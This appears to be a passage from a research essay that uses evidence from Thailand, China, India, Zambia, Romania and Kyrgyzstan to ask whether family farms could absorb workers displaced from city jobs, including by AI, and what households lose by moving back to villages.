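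| Year | Farm workers in February (millions) | Farm workers in August (millions) | Unemployed in February (millions) | Unemployed in August (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| 1997 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 1998 | 11.6 | 16.5 | 1.48 | 1.14 |
| 1999 | 12.6 | 15.6 | 1.72 | 0.99 |
| 2000 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 1.42 | 0.81 |

In February 1998, seven months after the crash, farms employed fewer people than a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people had doubled. Many migrants had gone home by then, but there was little to do in the fields, and the survey counts people waiting for the farming season as unemployed. Even at planting time in August, farms employed about 300,000 fewer people than a year earlier.

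The World Bank's *Thailand Social Monitor* (1999) suggested that the rural economy could not support so many returning workers, and that many of them had gone back to the cities to look for work by August 1998. It presented this as a hypothesis because migration data were incomplete.

Farm employment rose by about 900,000 people, or 8%, between February 1998 and February 1999. Construction's share of dry-season jobs had halved since 1996, from 10.4% to 5.2%, a loss of about 1.6 million jobs. Villagers who usually spent the dry months on building sites had less reason to leave home, so part of the rise probably came from people who never went to the city that year.

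The World Bank also reports a more favourable finding by economists at Thailand's planning agency, that farming played an important part in cushioning the crisis. They compared employment with the level expected from earlier trends. Because Thai farms had been losing workers for years, a farm workforce that held steady was larger than it would have been without the crisis. On this evidence, Thai farms slowed the loss of jobs for about a year but did not provide work for everyone who came home.

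In the planting season of 2000, 81% of people who had a job but worked less than 20 hours a week were in farming. Their number had grown from about 436,000 in August 1996 to 796,000.

Some people turned to other work. The number of "professional and technical" workers rose by 198,300 between August 1998 and August 1999, despite the slump. The category includes traditional masseurs, monks and dancers as well as doctors, and Paitoonpong thinks the occupations that were easy to enter became a safety net for people who had lost their jobs.

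### Weak currencies and recent ties

Falling currencies helped farmers. One dollar bought 25 baht before the crisis and 55 in January 1998, so a tonne of rice sold abroad for $300 would have brought the exporter 7,500 baht before the crisis and 16,500 that January.

In practice, Thai farmers gained far less. Hooke and colleagues explain that rice growers waited a long time for higher prices to reach them, and that interest rates above 20% made it hard to borrow to plant more. Neighbouring countries with weak currencies were trying to sell the same crops, which pushed down dollar prices. Thailand's crop export earnings fell from $6.1 billion in 1996 to $4.5 billion in 1998. Even at the late-1998 rate of 35 baht to the dollar, the 1998 earnings were worth about 158 billion baht, slightly more than the 153 billion of 1996. The weak baht thus protected farm earnings from the slump, but shop prices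 had also risen.

Higher crop prices also helped some villagers and hurt others. About a quarter of Thais lived in farm households that grew more than they ate, and these households gained even though they paid more for fertiliser and other supplies. Households that bought rice had to pay more for it just as returning relatives gave them more people to feed.

Most Thai migrants had not been away from the land for long. Close to three million of the country's roughly 20 million farm workers had left farming since 1989, so a welder laid off in 1997 had often planted rice as a teenager. The World Bank cites a village study by the International Fund for Agricultural Development, in which extended families or local temples took in migrants who had no close relatives left. Villagers also shared out the jobs in small local businesses so more people had some work.

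*Economic Boom, Financial Bust, and the Fate of Thai Agriculture* warned that farming might no longer absorb spare workers as it had in the past. Farmers had bought machines during the boom, and some farmland had been permanently converted to other uses.

### The families that lost most

A 2002 study by Fabrizio Bresciani and colleagues found that poor farmers in Thailand suffered more than those in Indonesia because the Thai farmers depended more on income from the city.

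Hooke and colleagues' view that farm incomes probably rose in Thailand and fell in Indonesia seems to clash with this, but it concerns only earnings from farming. A poor family in north-east Thailand could get a better price for its rice and still be worse off because a son in Bangkok had stopped sending money. Between early 1996 and early 1998, the share of people in poverty rose from 14.9% to 16.9% in rural Thailand and from 3.8% to 4.4% in the towns. Hooke and colleagues attribute part of the rural increase to people whose incomes had fallen below the poverty line in the city and who then moved back to the countryside.

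Subhadhira, Simaraks and Srila (2004), in *The Economic Crisis and Rural Households in Thailand*, cite a 1998 survey that found a 90% drop in the money migrants sent home. They visited four villages in the north-east in October 2000, interviewing 26 heads of household and a group of well-informed residents in each village.

In the village called Ban Kalasin in the study, 43% of households had no land. The farmland was poorly suited to rice, and villagers grew it on only a tenth of the land. So many returning workers took up fishing in the nearby reservoir that the price of fish fell. The daily wage for farm work dropped from 120 to 100 baht, and the same happened in another village with few jobs outside farming. In the Indian districts that Kaur studied, wages did not fall in bad years, but the drop in these villages suggests that wages can fall when many people come home at once.

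Ban Mukdahan, on the Mekong River, had irrigated fields and traded garlic and other goods with Laos. Most people who returned there did not want paid farm work, and local farmers hired cheaper workers from across the border. One former factory worker set up a group that sewed sportswear for factories in Bangkok and nearby.

Some poor families with little land barely noticed the crisis because they lived on day labour and fishing, found most of their work in the village and depended little on the world outside it. Most households in the four villages depended at least partly on non-farm work and were moderately affected. These are villagers' own accounts, given about two years after the worst of the slump, and four villages cannot represent the whole region. Still, the accounts fit Bresciani's finding that reliance on city income decided who lost.

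Sandi and Winters measured the cost to host families in Indonesia. They used a survey of more than 30,000 people that began in 1993 to study adults who moved to another district for at least six months between 1998 and 2000. They then compared households that gained or lost members through these moves with similar households that did neither.

By 2000, consumption per person had grown more slowly in households that had taken in more people than they had sent out. The households that migrants had left and the new ones they had set up were better off than similar households without migrants. By 2007–08, the host households had caught up.

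The comparison covers all moves, including those between cities, so it does not isolate people who went back to farm. It also leaves out moves within a district and moves by children. And people choose whether to move, so the families may have differed in ways the survey missed. But the short-run loss matches the expected effect of sharing a family plot's food, since the others eat a little less when a sister comes home.

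Average consumption does not capture everything families gave up, since some also cut back on schooling and health care.

### China in 2008 and 2009

Many of China's rural migrants worked in export industries, and when American and European orders fell sharply in late 2008, coastal factories closed or cut shifts. Chinese officials estimated in early 2009 that about 20 million migrants were out of work.

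Huang, Zhi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of the Global Financial Crisis on Off-farm Employment*, estimated from a national survey of rural workers that 49 million had lost jobs outside farming between October 2008 and April 2009. Half had found another such job by April. The other half, between 24 and 25 million people, were either working on the farm or not working, so at most that many had returned to farming and were still there in April. This is close to the official figure of 20 million, although that figure covered only migrants.

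By August 2009, less than 2% of the rural labour force was still unemployed because of the crisis. Some of that improvement may not reflect new wage jobs, because laid-off workers who had taken up farming for their families would no longer have counted as unemployed. Farms are also busier in August than in April, which may explain part of the drop.

But a large share of the 49 million found other jobs within months. The government was spending heavily on railways, roads and housing, and foreign orders soon picked up. Most migrants also still had a claim to contracted land at home, so they had somewhere to wait for work.

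### Thailand in 2020

Thais next returned to their villages in large numbers in the spring of 2020, when the government closed much of Bangkok and other cities to slow the spread of Covid-19. Asia Times reported that analysts expected about seven million people to lose their jobs, compared with one to two million in 1997–98.

The Thai economist Nipon Poapongsakorn thought that agriculture had been a good safety net in 1998 but no longer was, because rural households had come to earn about two-thirds of their income outside farming. A slump in the cities therefore hit most of a village family's income directly, just when the family had another person to feed.

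The farms were in worse shape than in 1998. Two years of drought had cut harvests, and world prices for rice, sugar, cassava and rubber were low. The baht had not collapsed this time, so exporters did not gain from a weaker currency. The president of the rice exporters' association expected farmers to plant more land because so many people had come home, but he doubted that Thailand could sell the extra rice. Government subsidies kept Thai rice $70 to $80 a tonne above competitors' prices, and he predicted another huge stockpile.

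The state had to step in instead, offering 5,000 baht (about $154) a month for three months to those hardest hit. It expected up to 10 million applicants. About 27 million people applied, equal to nearly four-fifths of the labour force, and the government agreed to pay 15 to 16 million of them. Many people will apply for free money even if they aren't desperate, so the number of applications overstates the need. The forecast of seven million job losses was made in the first weeks of the lockdown, and Thailand's official unemployment rate in fact stayed below 3%, though it leaves out people who were helping on a parent's farm because they had no other work.

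The Nation's *Thai Employment Drops Amid Floods and Price Rises, Says Economic Council* (2025) reports that farm employment in Thailand was still falling in the third quarter of 2025 and that floods made the decline worse, while employment outside farming grew modestly.

### The return to the city

Most of the Thai workers Subhadhira and colleagues asked about wanted to go back to city work as soon as they could. In Ban Kalasin, most eventually returned to Bangkok, even though work there paid less than before. The fewest went back from Ban Khon Kaen, where most migrants had been builders and had few other jobs open to them.

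By February 2000, less than three years after the crash, Thailand had slightly more people in work than in February 1997. Construction still employed only about half its pre-crisis share of dry-season workers, but growth in services and commerce had made up for the lost building jobs in the cities. Villages no longer had to feed as many of the people who had held those jobs.

South Korea's economy grew strongly in 1999, and China's factories were hiring again within a year of the layoffs. Recovery was slower in Indonesia, but Sandi and Winters suggest that host households there may have caught up partly because some of their guests left. In India, by contrast, many people who went home during the 2020 lockdown were still farming years later.

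The Thai crisis also displaced different workers from those office AI threatens. Between August 1997 and August 1999, the number of employed Thais with no more than primary schooling fell from 24.9 million to 22.4 million, partly because younger workers had stayed in school longer. Employed university graduates rose from 2.7 million to 3.3 million. The crisis affected graduates mainly by shortening their hours, and underemployment grew faster among clerks than in any other occupation. Because most graduates kept a job of some kind, the crisis did little to test whether they could live off a family farm.

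## Returns to the farm when city jobs stayed scarce

Where city jobs stayed scarce for a decade or more, people stayed on the land for about as long, and many lived poorly. This happened on Zambia's Copperbelt from the 1980s and in Romania and Kyrgyzstan in the 1990s, and in all three places people left the land again once cities or foreign employers were hiring. India's farm workforce had a much larger increase, of about 68 million between 2017–18 and 2023–24, but almost all of it was among women, most of whom had probably never left the village.

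Long returns to the farm like these are a better guide to the effects of AI job losses than the Asian slumps of 1998 and 2008, because those jobs may not come back when the economy recovers.

### India's farm share since 2018

The share of India's workers employed in farming fell from 49% in 2004–05 to 42.5% in 2018–19. When the government imposed a Covid-19 lockdown in March 2020, millions of city workers went home. Farming's share of workers rose and stayed high for years.

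| Survey period | Farm share |
|---|---|
| July 2018 – June 2019 | 42.5% |
| July 2019 – June 2020 | 45.6% |
| July 2020 – June 2021 | 46.5% |
| July 2021 – June 2022 | 45.5% |
| July 2022 – June 2023 | 45.8% |
| July 2023 – June 2024 | 46.1% |
| January – December 2024 | 44.8% |
| January – December 2025 | 43.0% |

These figures all come from the government's Periodic Labour Force Survey. The first three are from a column in Deccan Herald, the next three are from an answer the Ministry of Labour and Employment (2025) gave to parliament, and the last two are from the National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey Annual Report, 2025* (2026), which has the latest annual results.

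The share has started to fall again, but the size of the decline is uncertain because the statistics office redesigned its sample in January 2025 and warns that the 2025 figure may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones. The drop from 46.1% to 44.8% came before the redesign, so at least part of the decline is probably real.

The number of people in farming has fallen much less than farming's share of workers, if at all, because the whole workforce has grown. India had about 616 million workers in 2025, and the 43% in farming come to 265 million. The Week's *Why 7 crore new farmers in the last 7 years is bad* (2024) put the farm workforce at nearly 260 million, up from 190 million seven years earlier (a crore is ten million). Researchers convert the survey's percentages into people in different ways, so a gap of a few million between two estimates means little.

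Agriculture employed 56.7% of India's rural workers in July–September 2026, down from 57.7% a year earlier, according to Makhana Mornings' *India's quarterly unemployment falls as rural work participation rises* (2026). The share fell even though a gas shortage sent some city workers home in 2026. It was up from 52.9% in the previous quarter, but farms always need more workers once the monsoon arrives.

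### The claim that 68 million people returned

Himanshu, an economist at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, estimated that India's farm workforce shrank by 66 million from 2004–05, then grew by about 68 million in the years to 2023–24. The Tribune's *Reverse migration is here to stay* describes this growth as 68 million people returning to their villages, and presents it as a welcome reason to invest in farming. The economist Santosh Mehrotra also attributed an increase of nearly 60 million to reverse migration, according to Rediff's *More people now employed in agri than before Covid* (2024).

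The split between men and women makes a mass return of migrants very hard to believe. Women accounted for 66.6 million of the 68 million added farm workers, according to Drishti IAS's *Surge in Agricultural Employment* (2024), a digest for people taking India's civil service exams. That leaves 1.4 million men, or about 2%. Most Indians who move to a city for work are men, so a mass return should have added many millions of men to the farm workforce.

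More than 1.4 million men may still have gone back, because that figure is net of the older men who stopped farming and the younger men who left for the city over the same years. Without the pandemic, the number of male farm workers might well have fallen, and returning migrants may have kept it steady. Nobody has a reliable count of these migrants.

The dates are another problem for the claim. A large part of the increase came in a single survey year, 2019–20. Deccan Herald puts that year's increase at 45 million people. The *India Employment Report 2024*, by the ILO and the Institute for Human Development in Delhi, puts it at 30.8 million, according to Millennium Post's *Indicator of distress?*. The survey year ran from July 2019 to June 2020, and the lockdown began in late March. If interviewers spread their visits evenly, only about a quarter of the visits could have recorded people sent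 home by the lockdown. To raise the average for the whole year by 30.8 million, farms would have had to take in about 123 million extra people in the last three months, nearly half of everyone who had been working outside farming.

The survey's rules make such a jump even less likely because they classify people mainly by what they spent the most time doing over the past 365 days. A builder who went home in April and answered the survey in May would normally still have counted as a builder, since he had spent most of the previous year building.

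The Tribune also cites a survey by India's rural development bank in which the share of households that farm rose from 48% to 57% in about five years, and from 13% to 57% in Tamil Nadu. Returning migrants cannot have caused such a large change so quickly. The two survey rounds probably differed in which households they covered or counted as farming.

### Women on the family farm

Most of the new farm workers are therefore women who already lived in the countryside. The share of rural women in work almost doubled, from 23.7% in 2017–18 to 46.5% in 2023–24, according to *Official Data and Women's Employment in India*, an article in the Review of Agrarian Studies. It had been 35.2% in 2011–12, so part of the rise reversed an earlier fall. Goldar and Aggarwal, in *Explaining the Significant Hikes in Female Workforce Participation Rate in India*, found that women's jobs grew mainly in agriculture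 and that a growing share of workers were unpaid helpers in a family business.

Many of these women probably started farming because their families needed the food or the money. According to Deccan Herald, the number of unpaid family workers rose from 47 million to 68 million between 2018–19 and 2019–20, in an economy that had been slowing since 2016. The ILO report interprets the pattern as women joining the workforce in response to a crisis. When a husband finds less building work, even if he never loses his job, his wife may take over a field that the family used to leave to a tenant.

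*Official Data and Women's Employment in India* offers a second explanation, in which men leave farming for better-paid work elsewhere and women who have to stay near their children take over the fields. It argues that both explanations can be true at once.

A third possibility is that many of the women were working all along and the survey has only recently begun to count them. *What is behind the recent rise in women's workforce participation?* (Chaudhary and Thakur, 2025) examines new instructions that interviewers received for 2023–24. Before then, a woman who kept house and also gathered firewood or cattle feed for her family was usually not counted in the labour force. Under the new instructions, she counts as self-employed if she gathers them for at least an hour regularly, or on at least 30 days in the year. Interviewers also had to take special care to record work in kitchen gardens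 and with household poultry and cows.

Chaudhary and Thakur identified 12 activities that the instructions could affect, such as gathering firewood, growing vegetables and raising goats. The number of rural women self-employed in these activities rose by 1.1 million in 2022–23 and by 4.2 million in 2023–24. The 2023–24 rise made up 25.3% of that year's increase in rural women workers.

However, the new instructions can explain only a small part of the total. Even if they caused all of the 4.2 million, that is about 6% of the 66.6 million women who joined the farm workforce over six years, and some of the 12 activities, such as making papads (thin crackers), are not farming. *Illusory or real?*, from CEDA, a data centre at Ashoka University, finds that the rise in the first years came partly from an earlier change in measurement. It attributes the later increase to a mix of paid work and disguised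 unemployment.

Village studies confirm that official surveys have long missed women's work. Researchers recorded everything a sample of women did in Siresandra, a village in Karnataka. They found that 64% were working in the slack season and 92% at the height of the harvest, so an interviewer who visits only once could record either figure.

The Centre for Monitoring Indian Economy (CMIE), a private data company, uses a stricter test than the official survey, asking people whether they are employed today or were yesterday. For 2019–20 it put 38% of workers in agriculture, compared with the official figure of 45.6%. Mahesh Vyas, its chief executive, told IndiaSpend that the official survey can count someone as employed for the whole year after about a month of work. He described a woman who loses a job as a clerk or guard when a rural factory shuts. She goes home, carries firewood or shovels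 mud, and tells the interviewer that she is a farmer, but Vyas would count her as unemployed.

CSEP, a Delhi think tank, gives a more favourable account of the same years. It found that employment in growing crops was almost flat, and that two-thirds of job growth came from the non-cropping sector, which includes livestock and higher-value farming. It also estimated that 46 million of the 103 million workers added across the economy were employers or had regular salaries. But a woman who works in livestock can be running a decent milk business or cutting grass for the family's one goat, so the sector's growth does not show how many of these women are better off.

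### How far earnings fell

The average monthly earnings of self-employed rural women fell 12% between 2017–18 and 2023–24, from 5,584 rupees to 4,908 at 2023–24 prices, according to a 2025 article published by IDEAs, a network of development economists. Self-employed rural men's earnings rose 15%, from 12,132 rupees to 13,907. A self-employed couple with average earnings would have had about 6% more in total after six years. The figures cover village shops and workshops as well as farms.

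Women's average earnings fell partly because interviewers began including more low earners. If ten women earn 5,000 rupees each, and interviewers start to include two who earn 500 from selling wild fruit, the average drops to 4,250 although nobody has become poorer. The drop was steepest where the new instructions applied. After adjusting for inflation, rural women's average earnings in the 12 activities that Chaudhary and Thakur studied fell by 31% in one year, from 2,642 rupees to 1,818 at 2011–12 prices.

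Output per worker has the same problem. ICRA, a credit rating agency, calculated that farming gained about 21 million of the 42 million jobs India added in 2023–24, and that real value added per farm worker declined. The ILO report also found that the farm workforce grew faster than farm output after 2019. Under the square-root formula, growth from 190 million workers to 260 million on the same land would cut output per worker by about 15%. If the additional 70 million had already been weeding and milking but weren't counted as workers, measured output per worker would fall by 27% with no change in how much the families ate.

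The Indian figures are useful as evidence of what happens when better jobs grow too slowly, but they do not show that farms can take in 68 million displaced city workers. Manufacturing's share of employment fell from 12.1% before the pandemic to 11.4% in 2023–24, and rural families responded by putting more of their members to work for little or no money. If AI reduced the number of city jobs open to villagers, rural families could respond the same way even if no one moved back from the city.

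### The men who stayed in Maran

Some migrants who went home have stayed. Sajwan's *Back to crisis again* (July 2026) describes Maran, a village in northern Bihar that floods almost every monsoon. Ramesh Kumar Singh, who runs a local non-profit for returning migrants, estimated that 87 workers came back to Maran during the lockdown. About 40% of them, or some 35 people, have stayed and now work in farming and related trades.

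Lalit Yadav is one of those who stayed. He and his father had worked in Bhiwandi, a textile town near Mumbai, where he learnt tailoring. At home he sewed clothes for neighbours and then opened a small clothes shop, which now brings in 15,000 to 20,000 rupees a month. He also replanted his family's 0.38 hectares and bought two cows. The family grows enough to eat and sells the surplus.

The shop earns about three times what the average Indian farm family made from farming around 2019. The plot gives the Yadavs food and some extra cash, but they live mainly on the tailoring. Their return did not crowd anyone out, because other land in the village had been lying fallow too. The Deccan Herald column suggests that the same thing happened across India, where families had stopped cultivating some fields while the men were away. A returning worker who farms an unused field can add a whole harvest.

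Maran is one village, and Singh may know the successes better than the failures because his organisation exists to help such people succeed. A laid-off office worker would also find it harder to do what Yadav did, because villagers need clothes but few of them need someone to process insurance claims.

### The Copperbelt after the copper boom

The Copperbelt is a string of mining towns in northern Zambia. Copper mining made it one of the most urban parts of Africa. Mineworkers had regular wages and company houses, and many had children who had never lived in a village. Copper prices collapsed in the mid-1970s and stayed low for most of the next 25 years. Mine employment fell from roughly 60,000 to a little over 20,000 by 2000.

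*Counter-urbanisation on the Zambian Copperbelt?* (2005), by the geographer Deborah Potts, uses census data to trace people's movement out of Zambia's towns. The urban share of the country's population fell from about 40% in 1980 to about 35% in 2000, at a time when most experts assumed that African towns would keep growing even if jobs were scarce. The population of some mining towns also fell. Potts argued that people were responding sensibly to the loss of urban incomes.

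In *Expectations of Modernity* (1999), the anthropologist James Ferguson describes mineworkers he studied in the town of Kitwe in the late 1980s. The mines owned most of the workers' houses, so a man who retired or was laid off lost his home along with his wage. Many then went to the countryside because they could not afford to stay in town, whether or not they wanted to farm.

Ferguson found that a man's relations with his family mattered more than his skill as a farmer. Some workers had sent gifts home for years, visited often and behaved as village relatives expected. Others had adopted city dress, speech and spending habits and let their ties to the village lapse. These men dreaded going home, because relatives they had ignored for twenty years did not want to give them land or labour. Some feared witchcraft, a fear that people in Nairobi also described to Robinson and Riedl decades later.

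Farming also became harder as more people needed it. In the early 1990s the Zambian government cut fertiliser subsidies and stopped guaranteeing to buy maize in remote districts. A former miner in his fifties, weakened by years underground, could easily spend his small payout on seed and get a poor crop.

Many families stayed in the towns and pieced together a living from street trading, renting out rooms and growing maize on the outskirts. When the state sold the mines in the late 1990s, it also sold many of the company houses to the people living in them. Miners who had bought their houses and later lost their jobs still had a home in town, which gave them a reason to stay.

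Copper prices rose strongly from about 2004, and by the 2010 census the urban share of Zambia's population was back to around 40%. The shift towards the countryside had lasted about twenty years. The miners closely resemble office workers displaced by AI in that they were relatively well paid, had spent long careers in town and often had weak ties to a village. But Zambia is among the countries with the most spare farmland, and the Philippines and India lack such land.

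### Romania and Kyrgyzstan in the 1990s

The end of communism closed factories across eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, and in a few countries the share of workers in farming rose steeply. In Romania it went from just under 30% in 1990 to a little over 40% in 2000. In Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic, it went from about a third to just over half.

Romanian industry lost about two million workers during the 1990s, but farms gained only about half a million. Farming's share of employment rose mainly because total employment shrank by about a fifth while farms kept their workers. Many other workers took early pensions, and some went abroad. Still, from 1997 more Romanians moved from towns to villages than the other way, partly to escape rents and heating bills they could no longer pay.

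After the Soviet Union broke up, factories in Kyrgyzstan that had made parts for the other republics lost their customers, and the economy shrank by about half in five years. The number of people in work hardly changed, and farms took in several hundred thousand more workers. Farming kept people fed, but by the official measure more than half the population was poor in 1999.

Romania and Kyrgyzstan were both handing out farmland in the 1990s, so workers who lost their jobs could turn to farming. A 1991 Romanian law returned the fields of the collective farms to their former owners and heirs and gave plots to the people who had worked them. This created about four million private holdings, mostly of a few hectares or less. A machinist in a Romanian town could inherit two hectares just as his factory shut. Kyrgyzstan divided most of its collective farmland among village households in the mid-1990s.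 No country has a comparable stock of collective farmland to hand out to workers displaced by AI, though China could make it easier for its migrants to take back plots they have leased out.

The extra farm workers stayed for about ten years. The share of Romanian workers in farming began to fall soon after 2000 and was back to its 1990 level by about 2007. Romanians gained visa-free travel to most of western Europe in 2002, and very large numbers went to work in Italy and Spain. Kyrgyzstan's share returned to about a third around the same time, as its workers found jobs on building sites and in markets in Russia and Kazakhstan. The money they sent home eventually equalled nearly a third of the country's output.

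The post-communist case comes closest of these to what lasting AI displacement might look like. The old jobs never came back, most of the people who lost them had finished secondary school, and engineers and teachers were among those who turned to small plots. Workers displaced by AI might find it harder to emigrate, however. Romanians could leave because richer countries nearby were short of labour, which would be less likely if AI were reducing jobs there too.

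Romania's farm share of employment also depends on how work is defined. In 2021 European Union statisticians stopped counting people who grow food mainly for their own families as employed, and the share dropped sharply from one year to the next. India has been moving towards counting more such people as employed.

### China in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 an official from China's agriculture ministry told a national conference on rural employment that the government must prevent migrant workers from returning to their home villages on a large scale and idling there. The wording set off an online debate because it seemed to imply that such a return had begun. Caixin's *Why China Is Worried About Migrants Returning Home* (2025) explains that the conference was about keeping people out of poverty. More than 30 million people from households that the state counts as having escaped poverty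 now have jobs, and many would fall back into poverty if they lost those jobs. Caixin found no public data confirming a large-scale return.

Most of these migrants have a contracted plot at home, but the government issued guidelines on creating more jobs for them rather than recommending that they return to farming. The guidelines include paying the fares of migrants who travel to another province, which suggests that the government did not consider farming an adequate fallback.

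Fan (2026), in *China's economic shift may hinge on what migrant workers do next*, reports that a farm worker in China produces only about a third as much as the average worker. If workers moved back to farms, it would be much harder for the government to meet its goal of doubling output per person between 2020 and 2035.

Nationally, the movement of workers off farms has slowed but not reversed. The number of rural migrant workers grew by 0.5% in 2025, and the farm share is still falling, though more slowly than in the early 2010s. Construction has lost 17 million migrant workers in ten years. The average migrant worker is now 43, up from 39 a decade ago.

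In *Chinese migrant workers return home as urban jobs grow scarcer* (Financial Times), Langley (2026) reported from Longhui, a Hunan county that has long sent workers to factories in Guangdong. A recruiter at a state labour agency said almost every village now had some stranded workers, which he thought was bad for social order. The county's sports shoe factories employ 200 to 300 people, down from nearly 3,000 at their peak.

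Langley met Wang, a builder in his fifties, while work on his building site in Guangdong was paused. Wang used to make 15,000 to 16,000 yuan a month there and now makes about half that. A 35-year-old tiler who could earn up to 20,000 yuan in Guangdong expected at most 4,000 near home and said he would take it. Chen, in his sixties, had come back for good and lived on odd building jobs. None of the three described farming as his living, but Jenny Chan, who studies Chinese labour at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told Langley that some older workers do fall back on it and also take odd jobs.

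AI is at most a small part of the cause. Langley and the people he spoke to attribute the job losses to the slump in property and building, weak domestic spending, American tariffs and trade disputes, and factories that need fewer but more skilled workers. Ernan Cui, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, added that new jobs are increasingly concentrated in AI-related sectors, where a laid-off tiler is unlikely to find work. AI could therefore make it harder for displaced workers to find new jobs even where it was not what caused their job losses.

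Chinese graduates who take up farming are closer in age and education to the people whose jobs AI threatens first. Schwartz (2026), in *Chinese college graduates eschew urban life for farming*, attributes the trend to rising unemployment and fierce competition for city jobs. Local governments encourage it with tax breaks and loans, as part of President Xi Jinping's campaign to revive the countryside. Nobody seems to have counted these new farmers, so a few well-publicised cases may make the trend look larger than it is. A graduate who borrows to grow tomatoes for sale has also started a business that could fail and leave her in debt, in which case her fallback would be growing rice on her parents' plot.

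## What a household loses by leaving the city

A household that moves from a city to a family farm usually gives up a wage, reliable power, clean water, and nearby schools and clinics. It also stops paying rent, spends less on food, and has relatives close by to help with children and illness. Economists disagree about how much income people lose by moving to a village. Studies that followed the same people over time found much smaller losses than older comparisons did, though an office worker who has lost their job would probably lose more than the people in those studies. Most of these losses end if the household returns to the city, but a child who has dropped out of school may never re-enroll.

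### Cash income and the cost of living

Indian townspeople spent an average of 6,996 rupees a month each in the government's 2023–24 household spending survey, about 70% more than the 4,122 rupees villagers spent. Higher prices in towns explain part of the difference. Down To Earth's *Economic Survey 2026* (2026) gives India's last official poverty lines, for 2011–12, as 816 rupees per person a month in villages and 1,000 in towns, so the same basic standard of living cost 22.5% more in a town. If that price gap still holds, the average townsperson buys just under 40% more than the average villager.

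A family that moves into a parent's house may save more than this, because the poverty line is a national average and rents in Mumbai or Bengaluru are far above it. It also saves on food. A trader might pay a farmer 20 rupees for a kilo of wheat that a city family buys as flour for 40, so the family saves more by eating its grain than it would earn by selling it.

School fees, medicine, phone credit and fertiliser still cost money, and the average Indian farm earns very little. A family can therefore eat almost as well as it did in the city but be unable to pay for a bus to the hospital.

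In China, average disposable income in 2024 was 54,188 yuan per person in towns and 23,119 in villages, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. The village figure includes money that migrants sent home, so it would fall if many of them lost their city jobs.

### The dispute over the income gap

These averages compare different people, so they are a poor guide to what one person would lose by moving. National accounts showed non-farm workers in developing countries producing three or four times as much as farm workers. Gollin, Lagakos and Waugh (2014), in *The Agricultural Productivity Gap*, adjusted for the longer hours and better schooling of non-farm workers and checked the accounts against household surveys. A gap of about two to one remained, which they called puzzlingly large. If farm workers could double their output by changing jobs, it was hard to see why so many stayed.

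People who leave farming may differ from those who stay in ways that years of schooling do not capture, which economists call selection. Suppose five villagers would earn 60 baskets a year anywhere and another five would earn 30 anywhere. If the first five move to the city, average income is 60 there and 30 in the village. In a one-time survey, moving would appear to double a person's income, although nobody gained by moving.

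In *Reevaluating Agricultural Productivity Gaps with Longitudinal Microdata*, Hamory, Kleemans and colleagues (2021) followed the same people in Indonesia and Kenya for many years. They compared each person's earnings in farm work with the same person's earnings in other work, and likewise in villages and cities. This reduced the estimated earnings gaps by at least two-thirds. Differences in household consumption between town and country were also small, and no large gain from moving appeared within five years.

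In *Inequality, the Urban-Rural Gap, and Migration*, Young (2013) used household surveys from 65 countries and found that a fifth to a quarter of people raised in towns moved to the countryside as young adults. They earned much less than the townspeople who stayed. Young attributes this gap largely to schooling, because less educated people were more likely to leave.

Other studies that track people have found larger gains from moving. In north-west Tanzania, Beegle, De Weerdt and Dercon (2011) traced people 13 years after a first survey and found that migration added 36 percentage points to their consumption growth. *Migration Costs and Observational Returns to Migration in the Developing World* (Lagakos, Marshall and colleagues, 2020) used tracking surveys from six countries and found higher returns on average than the near-zero estimates. In an experiment in Bangladesh, Bryan, Chowdhury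 and Mobarak (2014) offered poor rural families about $8.50, roughly a bus fare, to send someone away for work in the hungry months before the rice harvest. Consumption rose by around 30% in the families that sent a migrant because of the offer.

The findings differ partly because moving pays some people far more than others. A typical villager's gain is probably positive but well below the two-to-one gap.

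### Why a displaced worker may lose more

Studies that follow people over time measure the effect of moving only for those who moved, and most of them chose to. Suppose a carpenter would earn 50 baskets in town and 48 in his village, while a payroll clerk would earn 60 in town and 20 on her father's farm. The carpenter may well go home when his mother falls ill, and he will lose almost nothing. The clerk stays in town, so the 40 baskets she would lose by moving never enter the data. If software then takes her job and she goes home, the carpenter's loss is a poor guide to hers.

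People who choose to return can also choose when. They can save up first, wait for planting time or come home when a brother needs a partner in his shop. A laid-off worker has less control over the timing, and many others may be returning at once. Hamory and colleagues studied migration at ordinary levels. Everyone in their Kenyan sample went to primary school in one rural district in the west, so most had grown up among farms.

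Only part of the clerk's loss comes from leaving the city, though. If her best remaining job in town, perhaps in a shop, would pay 35 baskets, she lost 25 when the payroll job went and loses another 15 by moving to the farm. Cheaper rent and food could cover much of the 15. How much income she gives up by moving therefore depends on what city work AI has left for her. If it has left very little, she gives up less income by moving because she lost more when the payroll job went.

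### Electricity, water and internet access

Villages have worse basic services than towns on every measure in the table below. The electricity figures come from ESMAP's *Access to Electricity*, a chapter of the 2026 edition of *Tracking SDG 7*, the yearly report on the UN's energy goal. The water, sanitation and hygiene figures come from WHO/UNICEF's *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000-2024* (2025). The internet use figures come from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026).

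| Share of the world's people with | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2024 | 98% | 85% |
| Safely managed drinking water, 2024 | 83% | 60% |
| Safely managed sanitation, 2024 | 66% | 49% |
| Soap and water for handwashing at home, 2024 | 86% | 71% |
| Internet use, 2026 | 82% | 63% |

Villages in rich countries raise the rural averages, and African villages fall far below them. In sub-Saharan Africa, 447 million rural people and 95 million urban people had no electricity in 2024. Based on the region's 2023 population, about 38% of rural people and 82% of urban people had power. Nearly 250 million more urban people have gained electricity since 2010, but the region's cities are growing so fast that the number without it has barely changed.

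In Central and Southern Asia, the number of rural people without electricity fell from 383 million in 2010 to 16 million in 2024. An Indian family that returns to its village will almost certainly find a power line there, although the supply may be erratic. But the countries with the most unused farmland for displaced workers have some of the poorest electricity coverage. The Democratic Republic of Congo has almost half of Africa's spare land by the estimate Jayne used, and only 22.5% of its people have electricity. In Zambia, 53.6% do.

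Having "access" to electricity can mean having very little power. ESMAP counts homes with a small solar system that runs lights and charges phones but usually cannot run a refrigerator or a milling machine. Even in communities with a grid connection, only 31% to 38% of households in Burundi, Liberia and Rwanda use it, because connection fees and wiring cost too much. A returning worker with savings could pay to connect her parents' house, which would also help the rest of the family.

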